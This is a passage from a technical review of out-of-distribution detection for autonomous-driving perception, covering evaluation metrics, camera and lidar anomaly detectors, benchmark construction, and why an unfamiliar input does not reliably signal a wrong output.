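A low known share indicates an unfamiliar object. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "truck" and 0.30 to "mattress", and the other names contribute nothing. "Mattress" then receives exp(2), or about 7.4, times the weight of "truck", so the known share is 12%. Because the vision–language model is separate from the perception module, this score depends on the input and not on how the module interprets it.

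The miss rate depends heavily on which other names are on the list. With a general dictionary as the source of those names, the best of the eight models missed 68.9% of the unfamiliar images. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead used 20 close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model, the rate fell to about 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 6%. The model could therefore recognise most of these objects if their names were on the list. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about training a network with an extra class for "anything else". They say this works only if the training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network will later meet, and they mention autonomous driving as a case where those inputs are different each time.

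## How well do detectors find unfamiliar objects and conditions in road data?

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, so a single OOD score per picture suits it. A driving frame might show fifteen parked cars, a row of shops and a mattress in the lane, and a score for the whole frame would mostly reflect the familiar cars and shops. Scoring each detected object separately avoids this problem, but it misses the mattress if the obstacle detector doesn't draw a box around it. Researchers have therefore also adapted OOD scoring to individual pixels and lidar points, so that every part of the scene gets a score.

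### AUROC, FPR@95 and average precision

A detector with threshold *t* raises an alarm on every item (a box, a pixel or a lidar point) that scores above *t*. Its true-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar items that score above *t*, and its false-positive rate is the share of familiar items that do. Both rates rise as *t* falls. AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, so it summarises all thresholds. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection*, or FPR@95, is the false-positive rate at the single threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar items, and it is 95% for a random score.

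*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) defines FPR@95 for lidar points as pixel benchmarks usually do, as the share of familiar points flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* uses the image-classification convention, the share of unfamiliar items missed when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The two definitions can give very different values. Suppose 94 of 100 unfamiliar points score 10, the other six score 0, and the familiar scores are spread evenly between 1 and 5. The AUROC is 94%. A threshold of 4.8 accepts 95% of the familiar points and misses six unfamiliar ones, so FPR@95 is 6% under the classification convention. Catching 95 unfamiliar points requires a threshold below 0, which flags every familiar point, so FPR@95 is 100% under the *DriveOSS* definition.

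Neither metric depends on how rare unfamiliar items are. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), each lidar scan has about 100,000 points, of which typically only a few dozen belong to an unfamiliar object. If a detector catches 95% of 50 such points with a false-positive rate of 10%, it flags about 48 points correctly and 10,000 wrongly. *Average precision* (AP) reflects this imbalance because it averages precision, the share of flagged points that are actually unfamiliar, over all detection rates. For a random score, AP equals the share of unfamiliar items in the data, or 0.05% in this example.

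### Whole frames

A score for the whole frame is still useful for conditions that alter the entire image, such as sensor noise or a new camera. In 2022, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues described such a monitor for Poly-YOLO, a fast object detector in the YOLO family, in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. An earlier version for image classifiers stored a normal range of values for each neuron and each class. These class ranges are uninformative for street images. A pedestrian covers a small part of the frame and appears in a different place each time, so most of the values recorded for "pedestrian" come from neurons that responded to something else.

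Hashemi and colleagues therefore dropped the classes and computed the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's value in one of the last layers, using 500 Cityscapes training images. A neuron's normal range is within about two standard deviations of its mean. These ranges form a single box around the training data, as in box abstraction, but with some tolerance. The OOD score is the share of neurons outside their range. The monitor compares this score with those of 100 calibration images to get a conformal p-value. It raises an alarm if the p-value is 5% or less.

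Using the last hidden layer, the monitor flagged 3 of 100 unaltered Cityscapes images, 7 of 100 with mild random noise, 91 with moderate noise and all 100 with strong noise. It also flagged all 100 images from KITTI and all 100 from A2D2, two other collections of driving images. Like Cityscapes, KITTI shows ordinary German city traffic, so the monitor was probably responding to differences in the camera and image processing. A developer would have to refit it for each new camera. The monitor was much less sensitive to mild noise, although that noise already made Poly-YOLO detect far fewer objects.

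### Individual boxes

An obstacle detector usually generates about a thousand candidate boxes per image, discards those below a confidence threshold and merges duplicates. For each remaining box, engineers can read the class logits and, in many designs, a feature vector. They can then compute the maximum softmax probability, the energy or the Mahalanobis distance as they would for a classified image. YOLOv8 has no final set of features for each box, so *FindMeIfYouCan* could test only logit-based scores on it.

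*Virtual outlier synthesis* (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the detector with artificial unfamiliar objects. It fits a normal distribution to the feature vectors of each known class, draws many vectors from it and keeps the least probable ones. In one dimension, the least probable of 10,000 draws typically lies almost four standard deviations from the mean. An extra term in the training objective then separates the energy scores of these vectors from those of real objects.

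The artificial objects exist only as feature vectors, so nobody has to collect or create pictures of them. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) uses Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, to compare this approach with making artificial images. Generating the images with a neural network made training unstable, and blending pairs of photographs made the detector worse at finding familiar objects. VOS's vectors lie just outside the known classes, but a real mattress may not produce a similar vector. VOS also requires retraining, so a developer can't add it to a finished detector.

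SAFE ("sensitivity-aware features"), which Wilson and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the detector unchanged. It takes values from the detector layers that respond most strongly to changes in the image and pools the values inside each box. A small separate network turns these into an OOD score. The researchers add slight adversarial perturbations to ordinary training images and train the network to distinguish the altered objects from the originals. The method therefore assumes that an unfamiliar object disturbs these layers in much the same way as an adversarial perturbation.

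VOS and SAFE can score only the boxes a detector draws, and the usual benchmark for such methods ignores objects that get no box. In the benchmark's driving version, the detector learns ten classes from BDD100K, including pedestrians, cars and traffic signs. The unfamiliar images come from COCO and OpenImages, two collections of general photographs. The benchmark treats every box on the BDD100K test images as correct and every box on the other images as wrong, then measures how well the OOD score separates the two groups. *FindMeIfYouCan* reports that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, drew no box on 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures. Retraining with VOS lowered these figures only to 54% and 40%.

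AUROC and FPR@95 leave out images in which the detector draws no box. Suppose each of 100 images contains one unfamiliar object, and the detector draws a single box on 41 of them and none on the rest. An OOD score that flags 90% of the boxes looks excellent, but it raises an alarm on only 37 of the 100 images. Some of those alarms may concern something other than the unfamiliar object, such as a rock that the detector mistook for a car while missing the camel beside it.

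*FindMeIfYouCan* therefore also measures recall for unfamiliar objects, meaning the share of labelled unfamiliar objects that the detector draws a box around and the OOD score flags. For detectors trained on BDD100K, output-based scores found about 3% of these objects and feature-based scores found about 9%. Detectors trained on Pascal VOC found about 14% of unfamiliar objects that resembled a known class, such as a fox, which resembles a dog. Such objects are usually the hardest cases in image classification. In object detection, the resemblance makes the detector more likely to draw a box, but also more likely to give it a familiar label. AUROC and FPR@95 barely reflect this difference.

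COCO and OpenImages contain many scenes that a car would never encounter, so a recall of 3% or 9% is not an estimate of how often a car would notice lost cargo. Some unfamiliar objects in the images have no label, and finding them does not raise a detector's recall. A lower confidence threshold would produce more boxes for OOD scoring, which could uncover more unfamiliar objects, but it would presumably also produce more false boxes on ordinary roads.

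### Pixels and vision–language models

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so engineers can compute an OOD score for every pixel too. A dog, for which Cityscapes has no class, would appear as a patch of high scores even if no obstacle detector drew a box around it. Many recent networks first predict overlapping masks, each with a class, and then combine them into a pixel map. RbA, or "rejected by all", uses these masks to compute a different kind of score, which is high for pixels that no known-class mask covers.

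The two standard benchmarks for road images, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, usually take Cityscapes as the familiar data. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one set of 100 test photographs from the web, which show a wide variety of unusual objects, and another of 382 images of obstacles that researchers placed on real roads. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.83% and an FPR@95 of 2.89% on the web photographs. Its method combines CLIP, a vision–language model, with a spatial filter for the road area, and needs no retraining. The baseline, Maskomaly, performs about equally well on the web photographs, but on the placed obstacles the new method's average precision is 4.68 percentage points higher and its FPR@95 is 2.43 points lower. RPL+CoroCL, which trains with extra unfamiliar images, still has the best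 results overall.

An FPR@95 of 2.89% is low by the standards of this field. But if that rate held across a two-megapixel frame, about 58,000 ordinary pixels would exceed the threshold, far more than a distant pedestrian covers. Their effect depends on how they are arranged, because a monitor can filter out isolated pixels and thin outlines around familiar objects more easily than a solid false patch in the car's lane.

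A method can improve its pixel scores without finding more objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds information from a vision–language model to an existing mask-based network, Mask2Anomaly. This raised pixel-level average precision by 6.4 percentage points on the web photographs of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. On the benchmark's placed obstacles, the object-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 69.8 to 70.1. The gain in average precision may have come mostly from filling in objects that Mask2Anomaly had already partly found.

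A vision–language model can also assess the scene as a whole, which could help when every object is familiar but the combination is odd, such as a truck carrying a load of traffic lights. A pixel score is unlikely to flag such a scene. A model such as CLIP can compare each frame with phrases whose vectors engineers computed in advance, so a new frame needs only one pass through the image network. A generative model that answers a question such as "Is anything unusual here?" produces its reply a piece at a time, with further computation for each piece. If the reply took two seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres before receiving it. That delay might be acceptable for recognising distant roadworks, but it is too long for a ladder falling from the van ahead.

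### Lidar points

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures that Nekrasov and colleagues cite. Lidar could help find debris because solid objects reflect the laser whether or not a network has a class for them, but a small object far away may return only a handful of points.

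Nekrasov and colleagues recorded their STU dataset with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Its unfamiliar objects include a computer monitor, a chair and a surfboard. They adapted several image-based scores to Mask4Former-3D, a network that assigns a class to each lidar point. The best baseline was an ensemble of three networks, with an AUROC of 86.74%, an FPR@95 of 58.05% and an AP of 5.17%. MaxLogit, a simple score in which a low largest logit indicates unfamiliarity, had a similar AUROC of 84.53% but an AP of only 0.95%. In one scan, the network labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle with high confidence.

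They also counted whole objects, requiring the predicted points to overlap the true object by at least 50%. The ensemble found about 17% of the unfamiliar objects and MaxLogit about 26%. Judging from the published recall and recognition scores, the ensemble produced roughly 12 false objects for each one it found, and MaxLogit almost 90. Both results cover only objects with at least five lidar points. They also exclude objects beyond 50 metres, because the labels in the main training dataset stop at that distance, which a car at 100 km/h covers in 1.8 seconds.

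In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) present LIDO, a method designed for lidar from the start. The network's semantic head labels each point. During training, it also computes a *prototype* for each known class, which is a confidence-weighted average of the feature vectors of the points it labelled correctly. The training objective pulls the points of each class towards their prototype. The contrastive head pushes the classes apart and makes the feature vectors of familiar points long. The researchers expect those of unfamiliar points to stay short.

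When the car is driving, LIDO computes three quantities for each point. The first is its distance from the nearest prototype, 1 − max similarity. The second is the entropy of its class probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. LIDO multiplies these two and divides by the largest such product to obtain the semantic score. The third quantity depends on the length of the contrastive feature vector f′:

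s_cont = max(0, 1 − ‖f′‖²/r)

The final OOD score is the average of s_cont and the semantic score, and the constant r is 5 in the experiments. For example, suppose a point has a maximum similarity of 0.6, an entropy of 0.5, and a squared feature length of 2. The product of one minus the similarity and the entropy is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the largest product is 0.4, the semantic score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Since s_cont is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, the final score is 0.55.

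The table compares LIDO with other methods on three datasets, with all values in per cent. The STU and DriveOSS scans contain real unfamiliar objects. For nuScenes-OoD, Mosco and colleagues inserted synthetic unfamiliar objects into real scans.

| Dataset | Method | AUROC | FPR@95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STU | Ensemble | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 |
| STU | LIDO | 93.67 | 34.29 | 14.99 |
| nuScenes-OoD, one object per affected scan | Ensemble | 91.79 | 34.59 | 18.34 |
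| nuScenes-OoD, one object per affected scan | LIDO | 89.33 | 39.70 | 6.79 |
| DriveOSS | P3Former network with RbA score | 89.80 | 45.94 | 3.53 |
| DriveOSS | LIDO | 91.70 | 32.66 | 4.44 |

LIDO's advantage on STU comes partly from its different underlying network, not only from its scoring method. On the STU validation scans, that network with a plain MaxLogit score had an FPR@95 of 43.49%, against 68.76% for MaxLogit on Mask4Former-3D. Its AP was only 0.97%, which the complete LIDO method raised to 27.53%. A simpler version that used only prototypes had a lower FPR@95 than the complete method, 24.84% against 34.86%, but an AP of just 1.89%. The extra parts mostly improved the ranking of the most suspicious points, but they produced more false alarms when the threshold was low enough to catch nearly all anomalous points.

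Even LIDO's output would need substantial further processing to serve as an alarm. In an STU scan with 50 unfamiliar points, the threshold that catches 95% of them would also flag about 34,000 ordinary points, so a monitor that raised an alarm for any flagged point would do so constantly.

DriveOSS tests detectors with a threshold fixed beforehand. Yan and colleagues recorded real objects such as boxes, ladders and shopping trolleys in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. They set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar points in a validation set, then applied it unchanged to scenes from the test set. LIDO again did best, but its intersection over union for unfamiliar points was only 1.07%. For every unfamiliar point it correctly flagged, it made about 92 mistakes, almost certainly mostly false alarms. These alarms also replaced correct labels, so the average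 intersection over union for the known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98% when the threshold was applied.

The other scores varied greatly between networks. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 79.43% on Mask4Former-3D but only 26.35% on P3Former. The P3Former result is far below chance, which means the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar points than familiar ones. RbA on Mask4Former-3D had the highest AP of any method, 12.57%, but its FPR@95 was 100%. It ranked some unfamiliar points very high, but, as in the earlier example with six low-scoring points, more than 5% of the unfamiliar points scored lower than practically every familiar point.

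Adding camera images to the lidar-only Mask4Former-3D improved its labelling of known classes on familiar scenes by 13.46 percentage points. On scenes with unfamiliar objects, the version with cameras labelled known classes slightly worse than the lidar-only version, and its AUROC was lower with all five OOD scores that Yan and colleagues tried. They suggest that camera features may make the network more sensitive to changes in the surroundings. All these results pool the five weather and light conditions, so they do not isolate the effect of snow or darkness. The training data also included some scenes of each condition.

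Computation is a smaller problem here than for generative vision–language models. Computing a simple score from a lidar network's outputs took at most 0.25 milliseconds per scan on a high-end desktop graphics card. LIDO took 68 milliseconds in total on the same card, which is fast enough for 10 scans a second but not for the 20 that the DriveOSS lidar produces. On the sparser nuScenes scans, with different hardware, LIDO took 38 milliseconds. The ensemble took 287 milliseconds when its three networks ran in parallel and 861 milliseconds when they ran one after another.

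### Where the unfamiliar objects come from

Few benchmark scenes show something unexpected that a car encountered by chance in traffic. The table follows the comparison by Nekrasov and colleagues and adds the two newer lidar datasets.

| Benchmark | Sensor | Source of the unfamiliar objects | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Camera | Placed on real roads | 275 images |
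| Fishyscapes Static | Camera | Pasted into real street images | 1,000 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Camera | Photographs from the web | 100 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Camera | Placed on real roads | 382 images |
| StreetHazards | Camera | Computer simulation | 1,500 images |
| STU | Lidar and cameras | Mostly placed on real roads | 8,022 scans |
| nuScenes-OoD | Lidar | Synthetic objects inserted into real scans | 6,019 scans |
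| DriveOSS | Lidar and cameras | Placed on or beside real roads, or met in traffic | 3,759 scans |

Only two of the 70 STU sequences with unfamiliar objects come from ordinary driving, although the team recorded several hours of it. One shows a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, two spotters watched a quiet road while a third person put down the object and a fourth drove past at no more than 50 km/h. They stopped recording and removed the object if another vehicle approached, so the staged scenes contain little of the moving traffic that would hide debris from the sensors on a busy road.

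Inserting synthetic objects is cheaper and safer, but it can leave traces that a detector might pick up. Mosco and colleagues took considerable care to avoid this. They placed computer models of objects on flat surfaces in real scans, kept only the points that the lidar's beams would have hit, and removed the background points that the object would have hidden. They then calculated how strongly each point would reflect the laser:

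i = ρ · max(0, −⟨n, r⟩) / d²

Here ρ is the reflectivity of the material, n the direction the surface faces, r the direction of the beam and d the distance. Doubling the distance reduces the reflection to a quarter, and a surface parallel to the beam returns nothing. Yan and colleagues object that even careful insertion of synthetic objects can't fully reproduce how real materials reflect, or the noise and gaps in real scans. The results give some reason for caution, since LIDO clearly beat the ensemble on the real objects in STU but lost to it on the synthetic ones in nuScenes-OoD. The synthetic objects may not be the cause, though, because the nuScenes lidar also has only 32 beams.

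A supposedly unfamiliar object may also occur in the training data without a label. Nekrasov and colleagues point out that this may be true of some anomalies in CODA, a collection of unusual objects found in existing driving datasets, such as traffic cones and barriers. Conversely, *FindMeIfYouCan* found people, one of the known classes, in images that an earlier benchmark treated as containing only unfamiliar objects. The earlier benchmark penalized a detector for correctly boxing one of these people unless the OOD score flagged the box.

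For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues checked the miscellaneous categories of two large training datasets and chose objects that did not occur there. One of those datasets, SemanticKITTI, puts garbage bins and advertising posts in a class called "other-object", which is usually ignored during training. DriveOSS also uses SemanticKITTI for training, but it counts small bins and advertising signs as unfamiliar when they stand on or right beside the road. The networks have therefore probably seen similar objects many times. This could inflate the DriveOSS results, because Nekrasov and colleagues noticed that current methods react especially strongly to objects that were present but ignored during training.

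The choice of threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. In the road convention, FPR@95 uses the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar items in the test set, which a developer could not know in advance. Setting the threshold on the DriveOSS validation set is fairer, because its recordings are separate from the test set. But the same team collected both sets with the same car, and both contain the same general kinds of unfamiliar object. A threshold set using ladders and shopping trolleys may not catch 95% of the other kinds of object that a car later meets on the road.

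Chen and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, worked entirely in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on images of one town and measured how far the features of a new image lay from the centre of the training features. The distances were about 180 to 200 for images of the training town, 220 to 260 for images of other towns, and 260 to 280 for unrelated pictures, such as photographs of animals. They chose a threshold of 240 after looking at a histogram of these same groups, including the unfamiliar data. This threshold still accepts some images from other towns.

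To validate the threshold, they took noisy images with distances between 235 and 245 and removed those that the monitor flagged. The average intersection over union of the detector's output rose from 0.0284 to 0.0354, which they describe as a 24.6% improvement. Both values are close to zero, so the detector had almost completely failed, even on the images that the monitor accepted.

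## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the perception output is wrong?

Networks tend to perform worse on unfamiliar data, but there are many exceptions. A monitor has to judge outputs one at a time, so it cannot assume that an unfamiliar input has produced a wrong output. A monitor that treats every OOD alarm as a perception error relies on three premises: the detector raises an alarm on all unfamiliar inputs and no others, the perception module is wrong on every unfamiliar input, and it is right on every familiar one. If all three were true, every alarm would mark an error and the car could trust the output on every other frame. Guérin and colleagues trace this reasoning to the belief that a network's knowledge is equivalent to the contents of its training data.

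### The four combinations

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the output can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) includes driving examples of several. It pairs each of 100 ordinary routes in the CARLA driving simulator with a copy that keeps the same road, traffic and driving task but has one unfamiliar element, such as a strange obstacle or an altered sign.

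Ordinary stop signs are familiar inputs, and driving models usually handle them correctly. SimLingo, a model that drives from a single front camera, committed a stop-sign offence in only 6% of scenarios with ordinary signs. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered the signs with snow, stickers and other textures, three of the four strongest models did as well as before, despite the unfamiliar input. SimLingo's offence rate rose to 33%, but it still recognised the signs and only stopped too far from the line.

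Other unfamiliar scenes did cause perception errors. TransFuser++, which combines cameras with lidar, output no bounding box for a large obstacle in its lane, although the obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data.

The perception output can be wrong even when the input is familiar. A detector may miss a pedestrian beside a parked van, even if its training images include thousands of similar pedestrians, because the van hides her legs or because the network never learned such images well. Dario and colleagues add that some failures come from faults that aren't reflected in the input. For example, a memory fault that corrupts one of the network's weights can make the output wrong on an ordinary street.

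A perfect OOD detector would flag the missed obstacle and not the plain stop sign, as a fault monitor should. But it would also flag the snowy sign, which most models handled correctly, and it would not flag the missed pedestrian. Its value as a fault monitor therefore depends on how often each combination of input (familiar or unfamiliar) and output (correct or wrong) occurs.

### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

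Guérin and colleagues measured this for image classifiers. To separate the weakness of inferring an error from an unfamiliar input from the weakness of real detectors, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which collection each image came from. They used three collections of small images as familiar data and combined each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

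They then scored the perfect detector on finding the classifier's errors. For new classes, its median recall was below 93%, so in at least half of these scenarios, the classifier made more than 7% of its errors on familiar images, which the detector did not flag. Recall was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision also dropped considerably for these two groups because the networks classified many of the images correctly.

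Their brightness series, in which accuracy falls from 93.7% to 37.9%, can show how precision and recall depend on the severity of a shift. Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 brightened ones. It gets 630 of the ordinary images wrong, and the detector flags all the brightened images and no others. In the last row, 10,000 images of new classes replace the brightened ones.

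| Unfamiliar images | Classifier's accuracy on them | Precision for errors | Recall for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 75.7% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 87.7% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 90.8% |
| New classes | 0% | 100% | 94.1% |

The detector is perfect in every row, and only the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar images changes. Recall is also inflated because half of the images are unfamiliar. If only 5% were, recall in the last row would fall to about 46%, because familiar images would then contribute more errors than unfamiliar ones.

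These percentages come from classifiers of tiny photographs and do not apply to driving systems. But in a car too, a perfect OOD detector misses every error on a familiar input.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors in the same scenarios and found that they ranked differently on finding unfamiliar images than on finding errors. Box abstraction clearly had the highest recall for errors, but its recall did not stand out for unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a fault monitor from an OOD leaderboard could therefore miss the one that finds the most errors.

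The purpose of a monitor also affects how engineers should fit it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat these images as familiar, but an error monitor should not treat them as safe. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified training images out of the data used to fit a simple box monitor, its average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

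### Ten thousand frames

Unfamiliar frames are presumably much rarer on the road than in these tests. In a hypothetical drive of 10,000 frames, 5% are unfamiliar. The module's output is wrong on 20% of the unfamiliar frames and 2% of the familiar ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Unfamiliar | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 9,710 | 290 | 10,000 |

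A perfect OOD detector raises 500 alarms, and 100 of them fall on wrong outputs, so four in five are false (20% precision). It raises no alarm for the other 190 of the 290 wrong outputs (about 34% recall). Yet an unfamiliar frame is ten times as likely as a familiar one to have a wrong output.

More generally, let *u* be the share of frames that are unfamiliar, *a* the error rate on them and *b* the error rate on familiar frames. For a perfect OOD detector:

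precision = a

recall = u·a / [u·a + (1 − u)·b]

Better OOD detection can't improve either figure, because this detector already classifies every frame correctly as familiar or unfamiliar. Recall improves only if unfamiliar frames become more common, the perception module gets worse on them, or the module gets better on familiar frames. To reach a recall of 90% with the other numbers unchanged, the error rate on familiar frames would have to fall from 2% to about 0.12%.

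Suppose a real detector flags 90% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones, regardless of whether the output is right. It raises 450 alarms on unfamiliar frames and 475 on familiar ones, for a total of 925. About 90 of the first group and 9.5 of the second fall on wrong outputs, so the precision is 99.5/925, or 11%. Recall is still 34%, because the few errors it catches by chance on familiar frames roughly offset those it misses on unfamiliar ones.

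A detection rate of 90% may be optimistic. Li and colleagues tested output-based scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. In the example, a detector that flagged only 40% of unfamiliar frames would have a precision of about 7% and a recall of 17%.

An alarm is still evidence of an error. A randomly chosen frame has a 2.9% chance of a wrong output, and an alarm raises this to 20% with the perfect detector or 11% with the one that flags 90% of unfamiliar frames. A diagnostic graph can combine this modest evidence with the results of other tests.

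The assumption that alarms on familiar frames are independent of errors matters a great deal. Output-based scores, for example, also tend to be high for familiar but ambiguous images. Flagging these images is a mistake for an OOD detector, but the perception module is also more likely to be wrong about them. Suppose the detector still raises 475 alarms on familiar frames, but 95 of them now fall on the 190 wrong outputs. It then catches 90 + 95 = 185 errors, so recall rises to 64% and precision to 20%. This makes it a better fault monitor than the perfect OOD detector, with the same precision and nearly twice the recall, because its false OOD alarms catch half of the errors on familiar frames.

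### Driving under shifted conditions

In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven complete driving systems and found that success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the shifted routes. This is a relative change, which *BLUE* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark to test a driving model, writes as 100 × (M_gen − M_ID)/M_ID, where M_gen and M_ID are the results on the shifted and familiar routes. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data succeeded on 95.3% of the shifted routes, so nearly all of them were possible.

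Unfamiliarity made failure more likely, but the models also failed on many familiar routes and succeeded on many shifted ones. TransFuser++, which had the highest success rate under shift, failed on 21.5% of familiar routes and 38.9% of shifted ones. If half the routes were shifted and a monitor flagged exactly those, its precision for failed drives would be 39% and its recall 64%.

The harm also depended strongly on the kind of shift. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine success rate with a driving score that accounts for traffic offences. For the four strongest models, this measure fell by an average of 7.2% when the car had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, such as an altered sign or an animal. It fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout, and by 53.6% when it needed an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as waiting behind a completely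 blocked road.

Larger visual changes did not necessarily do more harm. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site reduced TransFuser++'s combined score there from 33 to 0, although the obstacle remained in the road. An OOD detector might barely respond to the missing sign, since many familiar streets have no such sign, but it could easily respond to the snowy stop sign, which did no harm to most of the models.

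However, Fail2Drive measures driving, and a drive can fail without a perception error. One of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors can't explain why its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. In one blocked-road scenario, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle and then planned to drive into it at full speed. Conversely, when cars were parked at odd angles, TransFuser++ predicted the usual angle from its training data but sometimes avoided them anyway. The 22.8% therefore can't be used as the error rate of a perception module. Gerstenecker and colleagues also don't claim that their results transfer from the simulator to real roads.

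### Objects of a new class

An unfamiliar element is much stronger evidence of a wrong output when it belongs to a new class. A *closed-set* classifier, which must choose from a fixed list of labels, has no correct label for such an element. The perfect detector's precision was therefore 100% for new classes in the experiments of Guérin and colleagues. But even if every unfamiliar frame in the 10,000-frame example had a wrong output, the detector would catch only 500 of 690 errors, a recall of 72%, because it would still miss the 190 errors on familiar frames.

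An obstacle detector can misclassify an unfamiliar object but still locate it correctly. If it draws an accurate box around a deer and labels it "pedestrian", the car will probably still brake. Something like this happened in Fail2Drive, where HiP-AD, a camera-based model, was more likely to report an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs. It often misclassified or ignored compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. A camera frame also contains many objects, and the output may be adequate for driving if the only unfamiliar one is a sculpture behind a fence.

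A classifier with an extra label for "anything else" can correctly label inputs from some new classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network gave this label to bottles and cans, presumably because they resemble cups, but not to hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.

### Unsupported outputs

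An alarm can be informative even when the output is right. Suppose that engineers tested a camera module on 50,000 labelled frames from clear days and found an error rate of 2%. This estimate applies to new frames only if they come from the same distribution. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) and *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) both start from this limitation. In fog the error rate might be 2%, 20% or 80%, and the engineers cannot tell which from the clear-day test. The module's output in fog may well be correct, but it is *unsupported*, meaning that no measurement justifies relying on it.

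This is probably the best defence of OOD detection as a safety measure. It doesn't require the false premise that unfamiliar inputs always produce errors, and it gives a reason for caution on all 500 unfamiliar frames in the example, including the 400 with correct outputs. The example assumed a 20% error rate on those frames, but a real developer wouldn't know the rate. Guérin and colleagues would count the 400 alarms as false because rejecting correct outputs makes the module less available. Both views are reasonable, so a monitor's designers should say whether its alarm is meant to signal an unfamiliar input or a wrong output.

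A supported output can still be wrong. An error rate of 2% means that some supported outputs will be wrong, and the 190 wrong outputs on familiar frames all have the support of the clear-day test. Support also depends on what engineers have tested rather than on what the network has seen in training. If they later test the module on a large, representative set of labelled foggy frames and measure an error rate of 3%, its output in that kind of fog becomes supported, even without retraining. A detector meant to find unsupported outputs should therefore compare new frames with the test data, but most OOD detectors compare them with the training data.

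Whether an alarm should mean "unsupported" or "wrong" also affects which score to use. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to changes that leave the label the same, such as a shift in an object's position. A camera module that handles fog well should produce much the same output with or without it, so a score based on that output may not react to fog. This is desirable if the alarm means "wrong", but not if it means "unsupported". A monitor of image statistics reacts to the fog whether or not the module can cope, so it is better suited to detecting unsupported inputs than wrong outputs.

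### Tests for harmful shift

Engineers can also measure whether performance has fallen. A *harmful* shift raises the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, while a *benign* shift changes the data without doing so. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this distinction into a statistical test. Let R_S be the average loss on the original distribution, R_T the average loss on the new one, and ε the tolerance. If each wrong output counts as a loss of 1, these averages are error rates. The test compares two hypotheses:

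benign: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

harmful: R_T > R_S + ε

Neither rate is known exactly, so engineers use confidence bounds. They first compute an upper bound on R_S from a labelled sample of the original distribution. They then compute a lower bound on R_T and update it as new labelled examples arrive. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on R_T exceeds the upper bound on R_S plus the tolerance ε. For example, if the upper bound on R_S is 3% and ε is 5 percentage points, the test raises an alarm once the lower bound on R_T passes 8%.

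An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single check at a fixed sample size. If engineers recompute it after every frame, each check adds to the probability of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use bounds that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously. If the shift is benign, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen value δ.

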